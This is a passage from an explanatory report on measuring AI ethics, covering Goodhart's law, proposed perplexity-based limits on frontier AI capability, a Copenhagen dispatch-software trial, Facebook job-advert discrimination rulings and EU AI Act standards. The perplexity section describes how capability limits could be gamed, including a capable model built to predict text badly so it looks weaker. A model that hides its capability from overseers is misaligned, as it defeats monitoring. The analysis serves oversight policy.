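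The 0-to-3 score doesn't measure the quality of an evaluation, so a developer could get a 3 for fully describing a badly designed bias test. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that outsiders can't judge an evaluation's quality until a developer discloses the evaluation.

### Measures that become targets

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law, as people now usually put it, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

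Suppose the employer notices the low override share and tells recruiters to overrule at least 5% of recommendations, or 50 in every 1,000. The good tool makes only 20 mistakes, so even a perfect recruiter would have to overrule at least 30 correct recommendations. If the employer instead pays the vendor a bonus for a low share, the vendor can earn it by making recruiters fill in a long form for each override. In both cases the share changes as the employer intended, but oversight gets worse.

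In late 2026, AI companies argued about limits on how capable AI models may become. Although the argument was not about an ethical value, it involved the same difficulty of inferring something unobservable from a number, in this case perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

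On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's perplexity scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed perplexity as a metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. He suggested "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" but didn't specify the first limit or who would check that companies kept to it.

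On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the equivalent curve for Anthropic. He praised loss as a research tool because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that a limit based on it has drawbacks that a complete set of rules would need to offset. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports two problems from Kaplan's post. The first is that developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and be helpful. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect this stage, which has its own difficulties with making models behave as intended. The second problem is that developers could use the time to find better ways of training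 models.

Pretraining loss can miss large gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining scores barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have done little to restrict GPT-5.2.

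Researchers who use perplexity only to describe progress can correct for this gap by also looking at other measures. Under a binding limit, a developer could exploit the gap by staying within the limit and putting its effort into reinforcement learning instead. Developers could also game the score itself. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, and so look less capable than it is.

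Another weakness is that perplexity is measured per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected on the day of Pachocki's proposal that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models each have a total loss of 240 on a passage, but one splits it into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their average losses per token are 2.0 and 1.5. The second model looks better even though both predict the passage equally well.

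No developer has yet worked under a perplexity limit, so the claim that Goodhart's law would apply to one is a well-founded prediction, not an observation. The two sides are also closer than they may seem. Pachocki wanted other measurements alongside perplexity and, as Larsen and colleagues note, named several difficulties himself, including comparison between companies and progress outside pretraining. Kaplan wants to collaborate on shared measures.

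The "model IQ" proposal also relies on an indirect measure. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity is at best a sign of capability, and capability is only a rough sign of how hard a model is to monitor, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how easily people can monitor them.

### The case for measuring

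These failures don't justify going back to unmeasured principles. An auditor can test an employer's claim that its recruiters catch 90% of planted errors, but nobody can disprove a claim that they oversee the tool carefully. Despite perplexity's faults, Larsen and colleagues defend it on similar grounds. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case (an argument that a system is safe enough to use) because it is a concrete metric. They conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development.

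Publishing a measure also helps others correct it, because they can criticise it in more detail than they could a general commitment to responsible development. Within two weeks of Pachocki's post, critics had identified the problem with tokens, the omission of reinforcement learning and a way to cheat, and a competitor had released its own figures.

Principles are easy to ignore when nobody measures them, as the development teams found when they wrote well-being into their projects as an aim they couldn't verify. Measurement can also expose neglect, and critics of existing measures need it to make their case. Reuel and colleagues could show that environmental reporting had declined because they scored 186 reports by the same rules, and the best evidence that AI ethics concentrates on a few principles is a count of 791 measures.

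Safety engineers also measure so that people can notice hazards in time to prevent harm. In the framework that Rismani and colleagues adopt, a hazard is a condition in which some property of a system has moved outside acceptable bounds, and it may lead to harm if nobody intervenes. For example, an employer that records a hiring tool's error rate for each group of applicants every month can stop using the tool when one of the rates rises. If it waits for complaints instead, it will learn of the problem only after people have lost a job, and it may never learn of it, because rejected applicants seldom know how the tool treated others.

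Measurement matters even more when outsiders have no other way to see what is happening. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data. That access is essential because the public would otherwise have to take the numbers on trust, as it did the principles.

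This is a strong defence of criteria that other people can check, but such criteria don't have to be numerical. An auditor can find out whether a recruiter may overrule the tool by reading the company's rules and asking her to try. This yes-or-no check covers a part of oversight that the override share leaves out. The defence also doesn't show that a poor measure is always better than none. A manager who sees a steady override share of 1.8% may feel reassured and stop looking for problems.

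### When a better measure is enough

Better measurement could address some of these criticisms. Planted errors can show which recruiters are paying attention. Dividing a model's total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the advantage of splitting text into more tokens. Repeating a fairness test every month shows whether the result lasts. Following applicants after a decision could show whether a component's score predicts harm to them.

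Other gaps require disclosure. Developers can already estimate emissions and count the hours that content moderators work, so a more refined metric would change little. Closing these gaps would take a legal duty to publish the figures, or access to the data for someone else who would publish them.

A metric can't settle what a value means or how much of it is enough. For dignity, researchers have questionnaires that measure whether people feel an AI system treated them as less than human. An employer can use one to learn that many applicants feel this way after an automated rejection. The scores don't show whether the applicants are right or whether the employer owes them a conversation with a person, so the employer also has to consider reasons, including the applicants' own.

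Dealing with Goodhart's law takes both better measurement and human judgement. Several measures are harder to game than one, and unannounced tests are harder to prepare for. But as long as money or permission depends on the numbers, people will look for easy ways to meet them. Someone therefore needs the authority to use their judgement and reject a system that meets every target but plainly defeats the targets' purpose.

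## Why a compliant component can belong to a harmful system

The tool that ranks job applicants could pass every test of its accuracy and fairness and still do harm if recruiters read only the top five applications. The objection that measurable criteria miss harms of this kind has four steps:

1. Assessors check what they can test before release.
2. What they can test before release is mostly the model and its data.
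3. Many ethically relevant effects depend on users, organisations and institutions.
4. So a system can pass its checks and still do harm, or fail to help anyone.

### How well the premises hold

Much current practice concentrates on the period before release. The review *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* found that researchers had seldom evaluated emergency dispatch software on new cases as they came in. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that a draft European standard on bias requires tests of a system's data and output but only recommends tests of its real-world outcomes. Early testing is valuable because a test before release can prevent a harm that a later test can only limit. But requirement-based AI ethics also allows assessors to continue testing after release.

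The claim about the model and its data is true of most published measures, over half of which assess the model. It is less true of the values with few measures. Every measure of dignity, solidarity, or freedom and autonomy that Rismani and colleagues found concerns how people interact with a system's output. ALTAI also includes questions about matters outside the software, such as staff training. The 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* apply trustworthiness to all the people and processes in a system's socio-technical context, throughout its life cycle. The expert group therefore included context in its definition of trustworthiness, but researchers then developed measures mainly for the parts that are easiest to test.

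Few people dispute that the effects of AI depend on the people and organisations using it. In *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*, Stahl and Leach (2022) applied ALTAI to the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme. They suggest seeing AI as a set of interlocking "ecosystems", whose ethical problems arise when the technology interacts with people and other parts of its surroundings. Similarly, the safety engineering framework that Rismani and colleagues use treats safety as a property of the whole system, in which harm can result from a bad interaction between parts that each work as intended. Some harms still come directly from a component. A rescue robot that detects only half of the people of colour it encounters is dangerous whoever operates it.

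One clear case is enough to show that a compliant system can do harm, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Five abstraction traps

Computer scientists manage complexity through abstraction, which means treating part of a system as a box with defined inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues described five traps that await people who treat fairness in this way. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), summarises them as the results of separating the technical from the social. The examples here use the ranking tool:

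| Trap | Mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling only some parts of the system | The employer tests the scores for bias but not what recruiters do with them |
| Portability | Assuming that a solution works in another context | A hospital chooses nurses with a tool built for hiring warehouse staff |
| Formalism | Reducing a social concept to what mathematics can express | The employer treats a selection-rate ratio of 0.8 as the meaning of fairness |
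| Ripple effect | Overlooking how the technology changes the people around it | Recruiters get out of the habit of judging CVs for themselves |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must involve technology | The employer buys a tool when it needed to advertise the job more widely |

A wider test can deal with some of these traps. An employer can avoid the framing trap by recording recruiters' decisions as well as the scores, and can notice ripple effects by checking again after a year. The formalism trap is a failure of construct validity, so more data alone won't help. Solutionism is a particular problem for requirement-based AI ethics, because people who write requirements for a ranking tool have usually already decided to use one.

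### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

A patient in cardiac arrest needs resuscitation immediately, so the emergency dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from what the caller says. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of software meant to help dispatchers do this. The trial ran in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. The model is old now, but accuracy was not its weak point.

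The software analysed each call as it happened and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer assigned the call at random to one of two groups. In one group an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, and in the other the software recorded the alert without displaying it. A dispatcher who saw an alert could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor.

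The model did well by the usual test of a component. It processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned confirmed cardiac arrests that emergency crews had not witnessed. It detected 85.0% of these arrests, while the dispatchers detected 77.5%. It had detected 84.1% in an earlier test on recorded calls, so it performed just as well in live use.

The trial then compared what dispatchers did with and without the alerts. After exclusions, such as calls where someone had already started resuscitation, it covered 654 arrests that the model had flagged:

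| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. If the dispatchers who saw alerts had acted on all of them, they would have recognised the 22 arrests they missed and recognised the others about 20 seconds sooner.

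The model's lead of 7.5 percentage points is not directly comparable with the 2.6 points in the trial, because the accuracy figures cover all 1,110 arrests, while the trial covers only arrests that the model flagged. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without seeing an alert, so the alerts could have added 9.5 points at most. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The trial is therefore good evidence that the alerts fell short of their potential, but weak evidence that they had no effect.

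The rarity of cardiac arrest may explain part of the shortfall. The model correctly left alone 97.4% of the calls that did not concern an arrest, which sounds impressive, but there were 167,939 such calls. The expected numbers of alerts are

true alerts: 0.850 × 1,110 ≈ 944

false alerts: 0.026 × 167,939 ≈ 4,366.

Only 944 of these 5,310 alerts, or 17.8%, would be right, while dispatchers were right 55.8% of the time when they themselves suspected an arrest. A dispatcher who had learned that more than four in five alerts were false had some reason to trust her own judgement.

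Across both groups, acting on every alert would have meant recognising 54 more arrests and sending 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%. Whether that is a good trade-off is a value judgement, as with the heart monitor's false alarms, and it depends partly on who else is waiting for an ambulance.

Blomberg and colleagues blame the result mainly on dispatchers not following the alerts, and say they should have given the dispatchers more education. They also recommend reducing false alerts. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the software gave no explanation of its predictions. The trial did not compare these causes, so it can't show which mattered.

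A more recent trial in Sweden had a better result. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 situations between 2021 and 2024 in which several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. The dispatcher pressed a button to compare the patients, and in about half of cases, chosen at random, the screen marked the one at highest risk. The researchers later calculated which patient had been most seriously ill, using vital signs measured by ambulance crews. Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to that patient in 68.3% of cases with the tool and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been right in 55.7%.

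The improvement is barely statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues warn that a different random seed in their handling of missing data could change that. The evidence that the tool influenced dispatchers is much stronger. They chose the patient with the highest risk score in 80.9% of cases when they could see the marking, and in 54.0% when they couldn't. They may have been more willing to follow it because they had asked for the comparison and had to choose someone anyway, whereas the Copenhagen alerts arrived in the middle of a call. But two trials of different tasks can't show whether that explains the difference.

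In Sweden, the screen also showed whether the model was confident, but this did not work as an aid to judgement. The information was useful, because following the model would have been right in 78.5% of the high-confidence cases and 67.4% of the others. Dispatchers nevertheless followed the model almost equally often in both groups, 81.7% and 80.3% of the time.

### Job adverts on Facebook

Between 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to show real job adverts in several countries, including France and the Netherlands. It did not target them at men or women. A lawyer for one of the complainants says in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* that the adverts had gender-neutral pictures and wording. Napolitano reports that in France, women made up 93% of the audience for an advert for preschool teachers and 6% for one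 for mechanics.

In online advertising, a compliant component can belong to a harmful system because the advertiser's choice of audience is only the first round of targeting. Platforms then carry out a second round without the advertiser's knowledge, as AlgorithmWatch explains in *Automated discrimination*. Facebook's algorithm learns from what users click, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

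An algorithm that maximises clicks can show men and women different job adverts even if all its predictions are correct. Suppose 3% of the women and 1% of the men who see an advert for preschool teachers click on it. If Facebook shows the advert to 5,000 women and 5,000 men, it gets 150 + 50 = 200 clicks. If it shows the advert to 10,000 women instead, it gets 300. The algorithm will therefore show the advert to women, and the men who would have clicked won't see it.

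On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had engaged in prohibited indirect gender discrimination. Indirect discrimination is a seemingly neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The institute held that the Global Witness research established a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. According to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a summary by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, Meta must also investigate how far its algorithm promotes stereotypes and counteract them.

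France's equalities regulator, the Défenseur des Droits, reached the same conclusion in October 2025. It recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Meta disagreed. It had argued to the regulator that its algorithms simply try to reach the people most interested in an advert, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine.

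Meta's comparison has some merit, because interests do differ and advertisers pay for results. But anyone can buy a sports magazine, whereas a woman who would like to be a mechanic can't choose to be in the audience for a Facebook advert, and doesn't know that she has missed it. Missing a job advert also matters more than missing an advert for running shoes.

The two cases fail different tests:

| Test | Copenhagen alerts | Facebook job adverts |
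|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's predictions | Would have missed the problem, since accuracy was as good in live use as on recordings | Would have missed it, since correct predictions of clicks can produce the skew |
| Settings and content that people put in | Does not apply | Would have missed it, since the adverts were neutral and Meta bans targeting job adverts by gender |
| Output | Would have given a warning, since most alerts were false | Would have caught it, since the skew appears in who sees each advert |
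| Behaviour of people using the system | Would have caught it, as the trial did | Would have added how many women apply for the jobs |

Facebook's adverts therefore only partly support the objection. An ordinary fairness metric can reveal the problem if someone applies it to the delivery of adverts instead of checking only the advertiser's settings. If half of the potential audience in France were women, the selection-rate ratio for the mechanic advert would be 6/94, or about 0.06, far below the usual threshold of 0.8. The Copenhagen alerts are a better example of a harm or failure that no test of the component could establish, because the result depended on what dispatchers did.

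### Barriers that tools don't reach

In a paper published at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, Ruster argues more broadly that technical tools are too narrow. Drawing on the literature, she identifies four barriers to responsible AI. Developers may see their technology as neutral, staff who notice a problem may lack the power to act on it, the work may be so divided that nobody understands the whole, and an organisation's culture may reward speed and growth.

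She then uses an existing framework of four places to intervene in a system: *parameters*, such as a setting in an algorithm; *processes*, such as a testing procedure; *pathways*, which include rules, incentives and flows of information; and the system's *purpose*. The barriers occur in all four places, but the technical approaches she reviewed change only parameters and processes. For example, a toolkit can help a developer find bias in a dataset, but it can't stop a manager from paying the developer a bonus for releasing the product early.

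Part of this mismatch follows from how Ruster sorts the approaches. She classes many questionnaires, impact assessments and audits as technical because they treat responsibility as a problem with known solutions. She classes approaches that address incentives or culture as sociotechnical. Given this sorting, the narrower reach of the technical approaches is unsurprising. The sorting is also one researcher's reading of the literature, and she did not count the tools or have a second person check it.

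One study she cites provides more direct evidence. Software engineers in the study could identify a wide range of ethical concerns without a checklist, but they feared losing their income, their prospects in the industry or their visas if they acted on those concerns. Better tests would give these engineers more evidence but would not protect them when they presented it.

### Widening the boundary, and what it costs

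Defenders of requirements can answer that requirements need not apply only to software. The duty that the Dutch institute placed on Meta, for example, applies to an organisation. An emergency service could require every dispatcher to practise with the alerts before using them, and could also require that recognition of cardiac arrests improve. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment also covers more than the model.

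Such requirements take staff time to meet, and a supplier can't guarantee compliance alone because it doesn't control how its customer trains people. They also bring back the problem of expert judgement, because assessors seem to agree less when a question is broad, and "has this hospital prepared its staff adequately?" is broader than "does this model detect 85% of arrests?" Widening a requirement may therefore make it more relevant but harder to assess consistently.

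Evaluation can also proceed in layers. Weidinger and colleagues proposed in 2023 that evaluators examine a model's capabilities, then how people interact with it, then its effects on wider society. Applied to the two cases, this gives:

| Layer | Copenhagen alerts | Facebook job adverts | What an evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does it detect arrests in recorded calls? | Does it predict clicks correctly? | Stored data |
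| Human interaction | Do dispatchers recognise more arrests? | Who sees each advert, and who responds? | A trial, or records of live use |
| Wider system | Do more patients survive, and do others wait longer? | Do fewer women become mechanics? | Data from several organisations over years |

Evaluations at each layer serve different purposes, so the upper ones don't make the lower ones redundant. Rismani and colleagues cite a distinction between evaluating a whole system, which can reveal a harm, and evaluating its components, which can help find the cause. If recognition of cardiac arrests fails to improve, the emergency service still needs to know whether the model missed them or the dispatchers ignored the model.

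Evaluating the upper layers takes a lot of time and resources. Copenhagen's trial lasted 16 months and processed 169,049 calls to obtain 654 usable ones, and its planned outcomes covered recognition and resuscitation instructions but not survival. The Swedish trial took nearly four years and ended before reaching its target of 1,500 situations because one of the researchers needed the results for a doctoral thesis. Few employers would run such a trial for a ranking tool, and the supplier might replace the model before the results arrived. Smaller exercises, such as giving dispatchers recorded calls with and without alerts, would need fewer resources but might not reproduce the pressure of a real emergency.

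Monitoring after release is cheaper than a trial and can continue for as long as people use the system. In Sweden, a committee regularly compared the model's risk scores with how ill the patients turned out to be. Early in the trial the committee thought the model might be getting worse, so the researchers retrained it on newer data. They updated it again when a second site joined. Over the whole period they found no steady decline in its performance.

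Monitoring of this kind depends on learning what happened afterwards. An ambulance crew routinely measures a patient's pulse, but an employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. To check for discrimination, an organisation may also have to hold sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or disabilities, which privacy requirements discourage it from collecting. Monitoring also finds a harm only after it has begun. About two years passed between the Global Witness tests and the Dutch decision, and the harm might have gone unnoticed if no outside group had paid for adverts. Stahl and Leach sensibly recommend combining assessment before release with other measures, since neither early nor late checks are enough alone.

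### Who answers for a wider system

The more people and organisations a requirement covers, the harder it is to say who has failed to meet it. Ruster calls this the problem of "many hands". Each developer builds one part, passes it on and knows little about the rest. In interviews she cites, developers readily acknowledged possible harms but regarded addressing them as someone else's job.

In Copenhagen, the developers supplied a model that met its accuracy target, the managers gave dispatchers too little training, and the dispatchers ignored alerts that were mostly false. Each group could blame another. On Facebook, users clicked on what interested them, advertisers chose neutral settings, and Meta says it was only trying to reach interested people. AlgorithmWatch warned that advertisers who use such platforms could themselves be breaking the law, even though they can't see the second round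 of targeting.

The Dutch institute dealt with this by giving Meta, which runs the algorithm, a specific duty to monitor it. That works well when one company can both observe the problem and correct it. An emergency service that buys its software has to divide the duties. For instance, the supplier could be responsible for the rate of false alerts, and the service's own managers for training and for checking whether dispatchers recognise more cardiac arrests. Suppliers can also document known flaws, and buyers can require this in the contract. But someone still has to be responsible for the combined result. Otherwise a supplier and a hospital could each meet their own requirements while dispatchers keep missing the same arrests.

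## Technical standards under the EU AI Act

Companies and assessors reach different results partly because each must interpret words such as "fair" or "appropriate" on its own. The European Union tries to settle much of this interpretation for everyone through harmonised standards, technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support a law. A standard might specify how suppliers must test for bias in tools that rank job applicants. Every supplier that followed it would run the same test, and assessors would at least be checking the same thing.

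### From a legal requirement to a presumption

Since 1985, EU legislators have put "essential requirements" into laws and left the technical details to standards. The Commission first asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI Act standards in 2023, and amended its request in 2025. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

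JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment, and then normally to a formal vote of the national members. The Commission reviews the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

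Citation creates a presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if authorities think otherwise, the burden of proof shifts to them. Companies don't have to use the standard, but a company that uses its own method has to show that the method satisfies the Act.

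Only one standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, is known to have completed this route. The dates of its adoption and citation come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation:

| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | EU legislators | Article 17 of the Act, on quality management |
| Request | The Commission | 2023, amended in 2025 |
| Draft for public enquiry | JTC 21 | October 2025 |
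| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Citation | The Commission | In force on 14 October 2026 |

Even after the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that the standard doesn't satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### The timetable

The standards are late. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them in July through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

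Systems already on the market by those dates are largely exempt until their suppliers significantly change the design. A private employer could therefore keep using a 2026 ranking tool for years without the new rules applying to it. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The standards on risk management (prEN 18228) and bias (prEN 18283) are still drafts, as the prefix "pr" indicates. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), JTC 21 finished its risk management draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. The enquiry version is dated May 2026. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be ready around May 2027, roughly half a year before suppliers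 of hiring tools need it.

### One procedure, many thresholds

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises itself and applies to every sector, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. In the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the committee wrote that quality "can be understood as compliance with all of the regulatory requirements" on providers. The draft has clauses on staff competence, data management, changes to the system and reporting serious incidents. A provider that follows them will have a method for meeting the Act's requirements on bias, but must look elsewhere for what those requirements mean for its tool.

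CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. A provider decides which risks are acceptable, identifies what could go wrong, estimates the risks, reduces them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider then keeps collecting information while people use the system. It must have objective criteria for accepting a risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

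Suppose two suppliers develop identical ranking tools, and both find that their tool wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants who have taken parental leave. One supplier has set its limit at 5% and the other at 2%, so the first can sell its tool as it is and the second has to improve it. With 10,000 such applicants a year, the first supplier would tolerate up to 500 wrongful rejections and the second up to 200, yet both could have followed the procedure correctly.

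The draft gives suppliers less freedom than this example may suggest. It includes a process for establishing the criteria and requires suppliers to take account of the "state of the art", meaning currently and generally accepted good practice. A limit of 5% would be hard to defend if most comparable tools achieved 2%. But this requirement helps little where no good practice exists yet, or where poor practice is standard across the industry.

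The standard would still remove some variation. All suppliers would use the same vocabulary, go through the same steps and keep the same kinds of records. Assessors might also agree more often, because whether a supplier justified a limit and stayed within it is a narrower question than whether a tool is fair. However, their agreement wouldn't mean that applicants were equally well protected, since two assessors could both approve the 2% limit and the 5% limit.

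A committee writing standards for medical scanners, credit scoring and hiring can't easily set a single number, as EU legislators did for laying hens, because one error limit would be dangerously lax for some systems and pointlessly strict for others. Fundamental rights make setting a limit even harder, and the draft has a non-binding annex on how their protection varies. The best argument for prescribing a procedure instead is that it at least makes each supplier choose a limit, record it and be ready to defend it to an authority.

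Napolitano is more critical of the bias draft, arguing that it still lets AI companies decide what "fair" means. A standard could settle the dispute over equal true-positive rates and similar selection rates only by requiring one of them or specifying when each applies. If it only requires suppliers to choose a metric and document their reasons, the two experts who disagreed about the shortlist could work for different suppliers, use their preferred metrics, and both comply.

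In its reply to an inquiry in February 2026, the European Commission said that it would review the standards with a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, standards should be clear enough to leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and their tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. The risk management draft might pass, because a limit that a supplier has carefully justified isn't arbitrary, even though two carefully justified limits can differ.

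The Commission reported that in one review, in February 2025, about a dozen officials examined all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each should cover. The Commission also rejected an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for the Act's quality management rules because that standard rested on a fundamentally different understanding of risk.

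### How far the standards look beyond the component

The same checklist partly supports the objection that measurable criteria miss harms in use. According to the checklist, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. Applied strictly, this would exclude many of the conditions that determine whether a system does harm, such as whether staff are trained to notice its mistakes.

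The committee hasn't applied it strictly. Quality management is about the company by definition, and the risk management draft has a section on the competence of personnel. Providers also have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes ordinary human behaviour. For example, a provider that sells its ranking tool as a second opinion should consider recruiters who never open an application ranked below fifth. Tests in real-world conditions can include usability studies as well as checks of the model's performance.

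The bias draft is narrower, since it only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. The amended Act removes one obstacle to such tests by now letting companies that use high-risk systems, not just their suppliers, exceptionally process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. The processing must be strictly necessary and meet conditions on security, access and deletion. The Act does not require the companies using these systems to look for bias.

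Both EN 18286 and the risk management draft are mainly for providers. A provider can foresee that recruiters may read only the top five applications, warn employers about it and redesign the screen, but it can't give recruiters more time. The provider may therefore benefit from the presumption of conformity even if an employer uses its tool in a way that wrongs applicants.

### Who writes the standards

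The people who write a standard that settles an interpretation for everyone have considerable power. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and make minutes and working documents public.

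The Commission, citing a questionnaire launched in March 2025, said that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the trade union confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance. The EU helps pay for these organisations to take part in standards work of all kinds, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to the trade unions.

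These facts count against the claim that only companies are represented on the committee, but outsiders can't settle the dispute. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission holds no official statistics on who the members represent, and the membership list omits their employers. An "independent" expert might be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to disclose their clients. A count of experts also doesn't show who wrote the text or who could afford to attend every meeting.

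The Commission also defended the role of industry, on the grounds that turning law into technical specifications takes technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the result. Members of the Commission's own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The same rule in JTC 21 would exclude every company that supplies AI systems. This is a good argument against banning companies from the committee, but a weak one against naming them, because naming them would not exclude any.

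ANEC seems satisfied with EN 18286, the first standard approved under the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC contributed from the beginning, and describes the standard as strengthening safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. No supplier has yet had to comply with the Act's high-risk rules, so it is too early to tell whether consumers will notice a difference.

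CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would give final comments on each draft before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the two bodies would skip the formal vote and publish the standard.

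Normally, the committee can revise a draft after the enquiry, before the members vote on it. Under the accelerated procedure, it addresses the comments in the next version of the standard. A consumer group that finds a serious gap during the enquiry may therefore see the standard published with the gap still there. Its comment can still matter if it persuades national members to oppose the draft, or the Commission to refuse to cite the standard.

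CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and stress that the enquiry remains open to everyone. They also say they consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. Delay would also leave suppliers to interpret the Act alone for longer, which standards are meant to prevent. But an early version may influence how companies build their systems long after the committee has corrected it.

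Speed will probably remain a priority. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the whole European standards system to make it faster and give smaller companies better representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

### The Ombudsman's request

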